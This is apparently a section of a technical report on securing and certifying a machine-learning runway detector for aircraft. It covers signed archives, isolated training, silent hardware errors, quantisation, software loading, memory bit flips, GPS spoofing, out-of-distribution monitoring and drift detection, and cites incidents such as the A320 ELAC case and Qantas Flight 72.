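The developer should therefore establish that the old data is genuine before signing it again. If it re-signs first, it may put a strong new signature on images that someone has already altered. A sensible order is:

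1. List the algorithm behind every signature, timestamp and log entry. NSA also recommends starting with an inventory.
2. Recompute the tree from the working copy and from the offline copy, on separate computers, and compare the roots.
3. Compare both with any hash that an outsider has held since 2022, on paper or in an old delivery record.
4. Investigate every difference, then sign the agreed root with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, timestamp it with a service that uses post-quantum signatures, and lodge copies outside the company.
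5. Keep the old signatures, marked with the date on which the developer stopped relying on them.

The evidence is weaker if no outsider has a hash. A match between an online copy and a tape that has been in a safe since 2022 is still considerable evidence, because a forger would have had to alter both. A match between two synchronised copies is almost no evidence, because a change to one is copied to the other.

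Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the P-384 curve as stopgaps where ML-DSA isn't yet available. Few archives should need them, since the developer controls the software for both signing and checking the data. Aircraft equipment is harder to change, and the NSA warns that the algorithms for checking firmware may be difficult to update during a device's life.

New signatures do not keep data confidential. NSA notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If an airline sent identifiable crew recordings to the developer over a connection protected by a vulnerable algorithm, and someone recorded the traffic, the developer cannot retrieve that copy. It can move its connections to ML-KEM now and transfer fewer recordings that identify anyone.

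## Protecting training and loading onto the aircraft

A signed archive protects the images only until a training computer reads them. Software libraries, graphics processors, conversion tools and a maintenance laptop then handle the data or the model. A fault in any of them can change the runway detector without altering the archive. In the object-detector experiments described earlier, attackers who could alter the training procedure succeeded far more often than those who could alter only the training data.

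### The training computer

Engineers can experiment on ordinary computers, but a model intended for aircraft should come from an isolated one, with no internet connection and no way to log in during the run. An automatic script could then:

1. Erase the working disk and install a stored copy of the operating system, so that nothing remains from earlier experiments.
2. Install every software library from an internal store and compare each file's hash with the manifest.
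3. Copy the dataset from the archive, recompute its hash tree and compare the root with the signed one.
4. Make the copy read-only and start training.
5. Hash the finished weights and write a signed build record.

The second step needs hashes because a version number alone does not identify a file. Someone who controls a library's download site can replace the file labeled "version 2.1" without changing the label. Installing a library can also install other libraries it depends on, so the manifest has to list those too.

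Hashing the detector's 3 TB at 1 GB a second takes about 50 minutes and confirms only that the files were correct when they were hashed. Training may read each image dozens of times over several days, so the copy has to stay read-only until the run ends.

None of these hashes would reveal a bug that pairs each image with the next image's label, because the stored files are correct. A separate program can catch the bug by comparing the labels that reach the model with those in the archive. A sample of 1,000 labels would be enough to expose this bug, but if 250 labels in a million had been altered, the sample would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of them. All the labels take up about 100 MB, so the program can compare every one.

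The manifest lists what should go into a training run, and the build record documents what happened during it. The build record contains the manifest's hash, the processors' serial numbers, any restarts, the training curves and the hash of the final weights. If a processor later proves defective, the developer can use the serial numbers to find every model trained on it. The build system should sign the record with a key that engineers can't use, so that nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

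In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how such traceability helps engineers find the root cause of an anomaly. As an example of the FAA's project-by-project approach, they cite a small neural network that Collins Aerospace developed at level D to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's submission to the FAA described the datasets, training procedure, tools and parameter choices.

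Under objective LM-03, EASA asks the applicant to document what "credit" it seeks from the training environment, meaning how far it relies on that environment as evidence for the model. The applicant must qualify the environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. This saves much work and is reasonable for errors that lower test scores, but it is weaker against a backdoor. The developer should therefore isolate the training computer and check its inputs, even if the developer claims no credit for doing so.

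### Processors that give wrong answers

A defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The defect may appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so a processor can pass its factory tests and fail later.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two large operators. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent errors, and Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 graphics processors, so it had about one such interruption per 144,000 processor-days. If training the runway detector takes eight processors five days, each run would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of an interruption at the same rate.

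The true risk is probably higher, since Meta could count only errors that stopped the job and that engineers then traced. Errors also cluster on defective machines, so most runs will have none, but a run on one of those machines may have thousands.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors and paired each with a healthy one. They first trained the same language model from scratch on both machines in each pair. The training loss was nearly identical, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its model began to drift too.

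They then fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. On a set of reading questions, the models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines were about as accurate as the model from the healthy machine, which scored 90.8%. On one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero.

An ordinary test would catch a model that scores zero. The drifting weights are harder to judge because they lowered average accuracy only slightly, and the experiment did not measure failures as rare as one missed runway in 10,000 approaches.

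Later work shows why watching the loss isn't enough. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the results of individual calculations while training small language models. Some errors caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly a model relates one word to another, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end.

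Their remedy is to calculate the queries and keys twice and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) instead look for suspicious changes to the weights and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

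Both methods were designed for language models. A convolutional runway detector has no queries or keys, so its most sensitive calculations may be elsewhere. Its developer can use a more general check from the cloud provider's tests, a short training run with a known correct result. Running it before and after the real training would expose many defective machines, though it could miss one that fails only occasionally.

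### Repeating a run

The runway detector is small enough to train twice from the same manifest on different computers. A random hardware error is very unlikely to affect both runs in the same way, so if the two sets of weights match bit for bit, the developer can be confident that neither run had one. A match does not rule out poisoned images or a faulty script, because these would affect both runs equally.

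Exact matches are difficult because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(1 + 10^8) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 1 + (10^8 - 10^8) = 1$$

Near 100 million, a 32-bit floating-point format can represent only numbers that are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million loses the 1. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. A graphics processor divides a long sum into parts and may combine them in whatever order they finish. The resulting differences are tiny but can grow over thousands of training steps.

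Ma and colleagues avoided this with a compiler that fixes the order of operations, and all 15 of their healthy machines gave identical results for the same computation. The detector's developer should try to do the same with identical processors and library versions, so that any mismatch would be a fault to investigate.

If exact matching is impossible, perhaps because the second computer has newer processors, the developer needs a tolerance based on normal variation. Xia and colleagues repeated their training without injected errors and used the largest difference between any two clean runs as the tolerance. Ma and colleagues retrained on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order. This changed 6.7% of the model's answers to the reading questions, and silent errors on most faulty machines changed no more than that.

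A tolerance based on only a few clean runs causes many false alarms. If the limit is the worst final error among five clean runs, a sixth clean run has a one in six chance of exceeding it. With 19 clean runs, the chance falls to one in 20. The developer should also compare the predicted corners image by image, because two models with the same average error can differ sharply on snowy runways.

EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible (LM-07) and for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is (LM-11). The analysis should consider changes such as replaced images, label errors and different random starting weights. A justified tolerance should be acceptable, because the objectives do not require bit-identical weights.

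### Starting from someone else's model

Many developers save time by starting from a general vision model and training it further on their own images, which is called transfer learning. The early layers have already learned to detect edges and colours, so the new task needs less data. But the developer usually can't inspect the millions of images used to train those layers, and may not have a list of them.

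EASA has three objectives for reusing a trained model. The applicant first assesses whether the model's original purpose, ODD, performance, documentation and licence suit the new use (RU-01). It then analyses whether the model's functions fit the new requirements (RU-02) and prepares to deactivate any functions it won't use (RU-03). For a general vision model, that could mean removing the final layer that names 1,000 kinds of object. RU-03 offers little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoor has no separate part that an engineer could switch off.

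The remaining objectives depend on how the developer uses the model. If it buys a finished model, it has to prepare and check only its own test set, and it can use the seller's documentation as evidence for most of the training objectives. If the documentation is inadequate, the developer has to meet those objectives itself. Without the original data, it could hardly show that the training was reproducible, so a poorly documented model would probably be unusable.

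With transfer learning, EASA applies nearly all the data and training objectives only to the datasets that the developer prepares for the new task. A developer could therefore check its own million images thoroughly and still know almost nothing about the data used to train the early layers. EASA asks for particular attention to the original model's version and documentation, but even good version control can't show that the original training data was sound.

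The runway detector's developer may be able to avoid the problem, because a million images are enough to train many vision models from scratch. The developer could train one version from scratch and another from the pretrained model, then compare them at airports absent from the training data. If the pretrained version is only slightly better, the one trained from scratch is probably the better choice for certification, because its history is fully documented.

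If the developer needs a pretrained model, it should keep the exact file, record its hash and test the model for backdoors. It should open the file for the first time on an isolated computer. Some common model formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.

### Converting and compressing the model

When engineers convert the trained model for the aircraft's small computer, they often replace its 32-bit weights with 8-bit integers. This change, called quantisation, represents each weight $w$ as

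$$w \approx s\,q, \qquad s=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{255}$$

where $q$ is an integer from −128 to 127 and $s$ is the size of one step. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, a step is about 0.004 and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002. But if one stray weight widens the range to between −5 and 5, the steps become ten times as large for the whole layer. A single corrupted weight can therefore make thousands of correct ones less precise.

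If compression could change the model's behaviour, EASA wants developers to assess it during the training phase, before the final test (LM-06). Later changes must stay within tolerances the developer set in advance (IMP-01 and IMP-04). The developer then verifies that the model still has its required properties (IMP-06) and measures the converted model's performance on the test set (IMP-08).

A trained model and its converted version can have similar total scores but make different errors. Suppose the trained model misses eight runways in 100,000 test images and the converted one misses nine. The conversion may have added one miss, or it may have corrected four and added five. The developer should list the images on which the two models disagree and look for a pattern, such as distant runways in haze.

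This comparison doesn't need labels, because the trained model's output serves as the reference, so the developer can run both models on large numbers of unlabelled images from survey flights without using up the test set. A reasonable tolerance might require 99.9% of corners to move by less than half a pixel, with an engineer reviewing every larger change.

The comparison should start from raw camera frames. If engineers feed both models images that the training software has already resized, they won't notice that the aircraft's software resizes them differently. Under IMP-07, EASA asks the applicant to assess such differences between the training and aircraft platforms, including their mathematical libraries. It also warns that existing hardware guidance does not cover graphics processors, which may not always process operations predictably.

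Conversion also breaks the chain of hashes because the converted file is expected to differ from the original, so an attacker could substitute another model at this step. The build record should therefore link the hash of the trained model to the conversion tool, its settings and the hash of the output. Conversion is usually much easier to repeat exactly than training, so two people can perform it on separate computers and check that the files match.

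### Signing the model and loading it

The developer then signs the weights and flight software as one package with a single part number, so an airline cannot combine new weights with an older program that resizes images differently.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how the software standard DO-178C applies to machine learning at level D. It finds that the files can be produced and loaded in the same way as those of conventional software. It advises against treating the weights as a "parameter data item", the standard's term for a separate file of settings, because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce. That is feasible for a short table of settings but not for millions of weights.

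Once the package leaves the developer, the relevant guidance is ED-204A and its American equivalent, DO-355A. They cover information security during an aircraft's service life and are written largely for airlines and maintenance organisations. Their subjects include aircraft software, ground equipment, network access, digital certificates and staff training. For the runway detector, an airline's procedure could look like this:

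| Step | Check | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Airline receives the package | Verify the developer's signature | A forged or altered package |
| Airline stores it | Limit write access and recheck the signature before use | Changes made in the airline's own library |
| Technician copies it to a laptop | Use a laptop reserved for loading | Malicious software picked up in general use |
| Aircraft accepts it | Verify the signature, checksum and compatible equipment | Tampering on the laptop, a broken transfer or the wrong unit |
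| Technician confirms the load | Read back the part number and hash | The wrong version or an incomplete load |

The part number alone is weak evidence that a model is unaltered, because an attacker can change the weights without changing the number. Some older equipment can verify only a checksum, so an attacker with access to the laptop used for loading could load an altered model. An airline with such equipment has to rely on strict control of the laptop.

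A signature also remains valid after a model is found to be unsafe. If the developer withdraws version 3 because it misreads wet runways, someone could still reload it by mistake or on purpose. The aircraft or the airline therefore needs a current list of permitted versions. Blocking every older version would be dangerous, because an older version may be the quickest safe replacement for a faulty new one, and Airbus needed to return to older software in November 2025 for this reason.

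### The Airbus A320 case

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

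The ELAC helps move the aircraft's control surfaces using conventional software rather than AI. The case is still relevant because a runway detector's weights also sit in computer memory during flight.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) traced the vulnerability to version L104 of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) software, running on a particular type of ELAC. Airbus told airlines to return to the earlier L103+ before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and the FAA's order covered roughly 545 of them, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

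Where the computer accepted new software, technicians loaded the software onto one ELAC, confirmed its part number and then did the same with the other. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. At that rate, updating the runway detector across its fleet of 300 aircraft would take 900 hours, and more if some units couldn't accept new software and had to be replaced.

The cause is still uncertain. The reference to intense solar radiation puzzled experts at the University of Surrey because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. *Struck by a cosmic ray*, an article on Space.com, reports that radiation expert Clive Dyer ruled out solar activity and suggested a cosmic ray, which can arrive at any time. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing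 factor".

Daniels (2026), who co-wrote DO-178C, offers a plausible explanation in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* He suspects that L104 added a function without cross-checks from the other channels or enough protection for its critical data, though he presents this as a guess. If he is right, the radiation need not have been unusual, because the new software could no longer tolerate an ordinary memory error.

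### Keeping the weights correct in flight

A high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory chip. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, and a common design uses them to correct one flipped bit in a 64-bit block and detect two. The computer should read through the memory regularly and repair single errors before a second one appears in the same block. Daniels notes that error-correcting memory does not protect data inside the processor, such as in its cache and registers.

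If the runway detector has 25 million four-byte weights, they take up 100 MB. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC cites an estimate that memory errors on aircraft could reach about 60 an hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November 2025 solar storm. At that rate, which is much higher than normal, the weights would have about six bit flips an hour without error correction.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit weight has an exponent that sets its scale, and Xia and colleagues give the effect of flipping exponent bit $j$ in a format with the same exponent size. If the bit was 0, the value grows by a factor of $2^{2^j}$; if it was 1, the value shrinks by the same factor. For a weight of 0.05, the possible results include:

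| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.049999997 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 17 followed by 36 zeros |
| Highest bit, if the weight is an 8-bit integer with the range −0.5 to 0.5 | About −0.45 |

One bit in 32 is the highest exponent bit, so at six flips an hour, one would hit such a bit about every five hours. The resulting enormous weight would probably ruin every answer, so a simple check on the model's output should detect it. Quantisation prevents such extreme values, but a flip could still change a weight from 0.05 to −0.45. That might shift the estimated runway corners only in certain scenes, which is harder to detect.

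Published measurements are not enough to predict how a particular detector would respond to errors. Xia and colleagues found that frequent errors injected during training could stop an unprotected language model from learning properly, but those errors affected calculations rather than the stored weights of a finished model. The developer can test its own model by flipping one random bit in a copy, running a set of images through it, and repeating this with a fresh copy each time. If 3,000 trials produce no dangerous error that escapes the aircraft's checks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such flips would cause one.

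Frozen weights are relatively easy to protect because they never change in flight. The computer can keep a master copy in permanent storage, regularly checksum the working copy, and reload the weights if the checksum doesn't match. At 1 GB a second, checking 100 MB takes a tenth of a second. The best time for a full reload is just before the approach, since the weights may have spent hours in memory at cruising altitude, where radiation is stronger.

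During the approach, the computer could repeat the check every ten seconds. An aircraft at 140 knots travels about 720 m in that time, so a faulty weight could still affect several position estimates. When a check fails, the computer should mark its recent position estimates as unreliable and alert the pilot that the detector is unavailable until the computer reloads the weights.

Data that changes constantly, such as the last computed position, has no master copy to reload. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of critical values, one with every bit inverted, and restored a damaged copy from the others. They also recorded how often copies had to be restored. A similar count for the runway detector would help airlines find units with failing memory.

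L104 was meant to improve safety, according to AeroMorning, and the earlier software did not have the same vulnerability. The runway detector's developer should therefore repeat its memory-error tests for every new release, even if the hardware is unchanged and the new model scores better on the test set.

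## Checking and recording data in service

Even with correct weights, the runway detector can give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Its camera can slip in its mount, a false satellite signal can shift the position the aircraft compares with the camera's, and the runway database can be out of date. Airports and weather can also change over time until accurate images no longer resemble the training data. Any of these problems could make the camera and the satellite receiver disagree by 20 m, but they need different responses.

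A crew can rarely identify the cause of a data disagreement during one approach. Franklin (2026) notes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that pilots may not know at first whether their own aircraft has a technical fault or interference is affecting the whole area. The aircraft should therefore stop relying on doubtful data immediately, and engineers on the ground should diagnose the cause by sorting the disagreements by aircraft, place and time.

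| Cause | Pattern across the fleet | Useful comparison | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One aircraft, at every airport | Other aircraft on the same runways show no error | Repair or realign the sensor |
| Spoofed signal | Several aircraft in one area during the same hours | Satellite position disagrees with inertial and radio navigation | Stop using the satellite position, report the event and mark the recordings |
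| Outdated database | Every aircraft at one runway, from one date | Camera and satellite data agree on where the runway is, but the database differs | Correct the entry |
| Drift | Many aircraft in one kind of condition, often gradually | Sensors and database agree, but the model makes more errors | Collect new images and consider retraining |

These patterns can be misleading. If a faulty camera update is installed on ten more aircraft each week, the fleet's error rate rises slowly, as it would with drift. Engineers would see the real cause only after sorting the errors by camera software version.

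### Range and rate checks

A range check rejects impossible values, and a rate check rejects values that change impossibly fast. At 140 knots and 10 frames a second, an aircraft moves about 7 m between frames. If the computed distance to the runway jumps by 100 m in one frame, the implied speed is 1,000 m a second, so the computer can discard the value and briefly use the last good one.

Airbus used similar logic on the A330, and it failed on Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigators, the aircraft was at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to spikes in the data for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At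 least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed greatly from those of the other two units, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB found this method very effective except when spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart. The faulty unit also sent its spikes as valid data, often because it had attached one measurement's label to another's value.

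Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation, so ordinary testing would probably never have produced one. The runway detector's developer should instead inject spikes and vary the gap between them, including gaps that match the duration of each timer in the software. The computer should also count rejected values and exclude a sensor that produces too many, even if each spike is brief.

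Errors that grow slowly pass both checks. If a false signal shifts the aircraft's satellite-derived position sideways by 1 m a second, no single step looks wrong, but after a minute the error is 60 m, more than the width of a 45 m runway.

### Comparing independent sensors

To detect a slow error, the aircraft needs a second source that the same fault can't affect. A second satellite receiver on the same aircraft isn't enough, because both receivers can pick up the same false signal and agree on the wrong position. An inertial system, which tracks movement from acceleration and rotation, is independent only if satellite positions have not been used to correct it. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) states that an inertial system fed false positions accumulates errors of its own.

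*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes Boeing's GPS Event Monitor, which compares each receiver's position with an uncorrupted inertial position and its altitude with barometric altitude. The monitor checks date and time against an independent count that runs forward from a reference taken at the start of the flight. It also flags a receiver that tracks too few satellites, leaves its navigation mode, or gives a large or unstable estimate of its own vertical error.

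An independent source isn't always precise enough to reveal an error. An inertial system that drifts by 1 nautical mile an hour builds up about 90 m of error in a three-minute approach. Checking the satellite position against it would reveal a jump of a kilometre, but not a shift of 50 m. The runway detector's camera could reveal the smaller error, although comparing only two sources shows that one is wrong without showing which.

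### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reports of spoofing by 193%. Aireon, which sells flight-tracking data, says in *Observations of trends in GPS anomalies affecting aviation* (2025) that most aircraft equipment in service was not designed for this much interference.

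Estimates of how many flights are affected depend on what each source counts:

- Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, gives Boeing's count for a group of 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025. They recorded at least one GPS symptom on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%.
- The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) cites an IATA estimate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022.
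- An EU commissioner told the European Parliament that about 40% of civil flights in Europe pass through affected zones, according to BTA's *Around 40% of civil flights in Europe operate in areas with jammed*. Passing through a zone doesn't mean that the aircraft's receivers failed.

The after-effects of interference matter most for a landing aid. Thomas and colleagues examined flights between August 2025 and January 2026. Both receivers had fully recovered before landing on nearly 81% of flights that had only lost the signal, but on only 37% of flights that had also had position errors and date or time errors. An aircraft spoofed over the Black Sea could therefore still have a faulty receiver when it lands somewhere with no interference.

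A list of affected regions is too coarse to show which recordings are safe. EASA (2026) listed 43 flight information regions, the blocks into which states divide airspace, as affected in the week to 25 November, and 49 in the 30 days to that date. The Amsterdam region is on neither list, yet Noëth (2026) reported that suspected GPS jamming on 9 November affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace. EASA averages its daily results over each period, which may hide a problem that lasts one day.

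Developers also can't count on a prompt warning from the authorities. The FAA lacks the tools to detect interference or spoofing as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 article by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The aircraft's own comparisons are the best evidence of what its receivers were doing on a particular approach.

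### ADS-B and authentication

Aircraft broadcast their positions to controllers and each other through a system called ADS-B. The broadcasts carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't verify who sent them. *Stone Soup* (2025), which tests aircraft-tracking software, notes that attackers can broadcast signals for aircraft that don't exist or jam the signals of real ones. ADS-B takes an aircraft's position from satellite navigation, so a real aircraft can also broadcast a false position if its navigation signal is spoofed. Signatures would help against invented aircraft but not against spoofed navigation, because the real aircraft would sign the false position.

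Each broadcast includes a code from 0 to 11 for the estimated accuracy of the receiver's position. A code of 11 means an uncertainty of less than 7.5 m, and 0 means more than 20 nautical miles. EASA looks for jamming by counting aircraft whose code falls below an acceptable level after a long period of good signals. It looks for spoofing by checking for impossible speeds between position reports. For example, positions 20 km apart, reported ten seconds apart, would mean a speed of 7,200 km an hour.

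This test would miss a false track with a believable speed, and it can also flag data errors that aren't attacks. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) applies similar rules to ships' position reports and finds that some alerts, including ones around Amsterdam and Stockholm, may come from faults in the data. It concludes that position reports alone can't prove spoofing, which is probably true for aircraft too. Ground stations can add independent evidence by comparing when a broadcast reaches each of them, because the arrival time depends on the transmitter's distance from the station. A signal takes 100 microseconds to travel 30 km.

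Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has a service that lets a receiver check that a navigation message is genuine. Murphy lists it among the options for future aircraft and expects the first certifiable standard for the next generation of receivers in early 2027. Authentication will not stop every attack. In meaconing, for example, an attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. The message remains authentic, but the receiver computes the wrong position.

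### Inputs unlike the training data

A working camera can also capture something unfamiliar to the model, such as a runway covered in volcanic ash. EASA expects developers to monitor for inputs outside the ODD. It says this could be fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much harder for images, for which it suggests an "out of distribution discriminator", a program that estimates whether an image resembles the training data.

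One way to build such a program uses the model's activations, the internal numbers described earlier in connection with poisoning. For a new image with activations $h$, the software computes

$$D^2=(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the training images and $\Sigma$ describes how their activations normally vary together. A large $D$ means that the image is unusual even after allowing for this variation. The developer sets the alarm threshold using normal images that the model has not seen.

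This score measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the model's output is wrong. The model may correctly locate an ash-covered runway that scores as unfamiliar, and it may confidently mistake a taxiway for a runway if the taxiway looks like thousands of runways in its training set. A projected image of a runway could also score as normal. The aircraft therefore still needs to check the detector's position estimate against other sensors.

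### How many false alarms the fleet would get

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one normal frame in 100,000. At 10 frames a second, a three-minute approach has 1,800 frames, so the fleet's 1,200 daily approaches produce 2.16 million. The expected number of false alarms is

$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 1{,}800}{100{,}000} = 21.6 \text{ a day}$$

That is nearly 7,900 a year. If a dangerous input occurs on one approach in 100,000, the fleet would have about four real cases a year, and pilots would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

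The usual remedy is to require several flagged frames in a row. If errors on different frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be $10^{-15}$, and the fleet would average less than one false alarm per million years. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so glare from a wet runway that causes a false flag on one frame will probably cause another on the next.

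Let $r$ be the chance that a false alarm continues to the next frame. The daily number of false alarms lasting at least $k$ frames is then about

$$21.6\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}$$

The table compares independent errors with $r = 0.9$. In both cases, the monitor wrongly flags one frame in 100,000.

| Flagged frames needed | Independent errors | Errors that continue 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 a day | 2.2 a day |
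| 2 in a row | One in 13 years | 1.9 a day |
| 3 in a row | One in 1.3 million years | 1.7 a day |
| 30 in a row | Practically never | One in ten days |

Because the flagged frames are correlated, the 21.6 a day fall into about two episodes, and waiting for a third flagged frame removes only a fifth of those episodes. Waiting for 30 frames removes more but takes three seconds, during which the aircraft travels more than 200 m.

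A rule that requires consecutive flagged frames also misses faults that affect every other frame, a weakness like the one on Flight 72. Requiring five flagged frames out of the last ten would catch them.

The developer can measure the real false alarm rate by running the monitor on the fleet without showing its alarms to pilots. By the formula used earlier for label audits, 3,000 approaches without a false alarm would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The fleet flies that many approaches in two and a half days, but the trial should last much longer, because such a short trial in summer would not test the monitor in snow.

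### Falling back to a conventional system

EASA expects the system to remain safe when the model can't perform its function. It distinguishes between the model's ODD and the wider operational domain, and the response depends on whether conditions are outside only the first or both. For example, fog may be too thick for the camera but acceptable for an aircraft using an instrument landing system, which guides it by radio beams from the ground. The input is then outside the ODD, but the aircraft can continue using the instrument landing system. If conditions are also outside the operational domain, the system should alert the crew, who then follow a procedure such as abandoning the approach.

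The fallback must not use the data that caused the alarm. If a false satellite signal triggers the switch to the fallback, the fallback cannot be a satellite-guided approach. The aircraft also has to remove the bad source from every system that uses it. AIN's *GNSS jamming and spoofing events present growing danger* (2024) quotes a warning from the cargo airline UPS that switching off GPS updates in the flight management computer does not protect the ground proximity warning system. That system could still give false terrain alerts, even some time after the spoofing ended.

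The detector shouldn't switch back on as soon as the data look normal, because an intermittent fault could make it switch on and off repeatedly. Boeing's monitor declares a recovery only after 20 minutes without symptoms. Since an approach lasts three minutes, keeping the detector off until after landing would be simplest.

### What to record

Recording every frame would produce 5.4 GB per approach and about 6.5 TB a day across the fleet, more than twice the size of the original training archive. The developer can instead record small measurements continuously and keep images from only some approaches.

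| Record | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Runway corners, confidence and alarms for every frame | To see when the detector's behaviour changed |
| Position, time and fault flags from each sensor, before the aircraft combines them | To find which source was wrong |
| Versions of the model, database and camera software, with the camera's calibration | To sort errors by version |
| Changes to the fallback system, and where the aircraft landed | To find missed runways |
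| Images from selected approaches | To label them and check the model's answers |

At 1 kB per frame, the measurements would take up about 2 GB a day. To capture the start of a problem, the recorder should keep the last 30 seconds of images in a 900 MB temporary store and save them when an alarm occurs.

The recorder should hash and sign each file and number the files in sequence, so that a missing number reveals a lost recording. For transfer, the NSA recommends encrypted connections that use AES-256 or post-quantum methods. The aircraft should delete its copy only after the developer's server has confirmed the hash.

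### How selective recording biases the sample

Suppose 2% of approaches are to snowy runways, and the monitor raises an alarm on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. If the aircraft saves images only after an alarm, 29% of the saved approaches will be to snowy runways. An engineer who treated the saved approaches as typical would greatly overestimate how often the fleet lands in snow. The aircraft would also save no images from approaches where the detector was wrong but the monitor raised no alarm.

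The aircraft should therefore also save a random 1% of approaches, or 12 a day, chosen before each approach begins. These recordings would take up about 65 GB a day. Engineers can estimate fleet-wide figures from the random sample and use the alarm recordings to study failures. If they combine the two sets, each approach that had a 1% chance of selection should count 100 times as much as one that the aircraft was certain to save.

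Failed downloads can bias even a random sample, so the developer should compare the recordings it receives with the flight schedule and recover the missing ones.

### Thresholds set before entry into service

For the continuous safety assessment described earlier, EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service to see whether the aircraft still meets its safety objectives. It also expects the data to cover near misses and to let engineers look for the root cause of a problem.

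The illustrative limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches allows 3.6 misses in a 30-day month of 36,000 approaches. Engineers can count misses without labelling images, because an aircraft that landed must have had a runway in front of it. If the developer investigates whenever a month has nine or more misses, a detector at the limit would trigger an investigation by chance about once in seven years. If the miss rate doubled, about 30% of months would reach nine misses, so the developer would notice after three or four months on average.

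A lower threshold would reveal the problem sooner but cause more needless investigations. The developer should choose the threshold before the system enters service, because afterwards it may be tempting to raise it to avoid an awkward result.

### Testing for drift

Counting misses reveals a problem only after the detector has started to fail. Drift tests check for earlier changes in the inputs or outputs. Sridhar and colleagues found such a change when their airborne vehicle detector encountered vehicles and conditions missing from its training data. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a review of standards and research, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague.

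The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two sets of measurements, such as the brightness of the training images and of last month's images. For every brightness level, software calculates the share of each set that is darker. The largest gap between the two shares is $D$. With $n$ images in one set and $m$ in the other, chance alone makes $D$ exceed

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

about 5% of the time. For two sets of 1,000 images, this limit is 0.061. If 55% of the training images but only 45% of the new ones are darker than some level, $D$ is at least 0.10, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. With 100 images in each set, the limit rises to 0.19 and the test could miss the same change.

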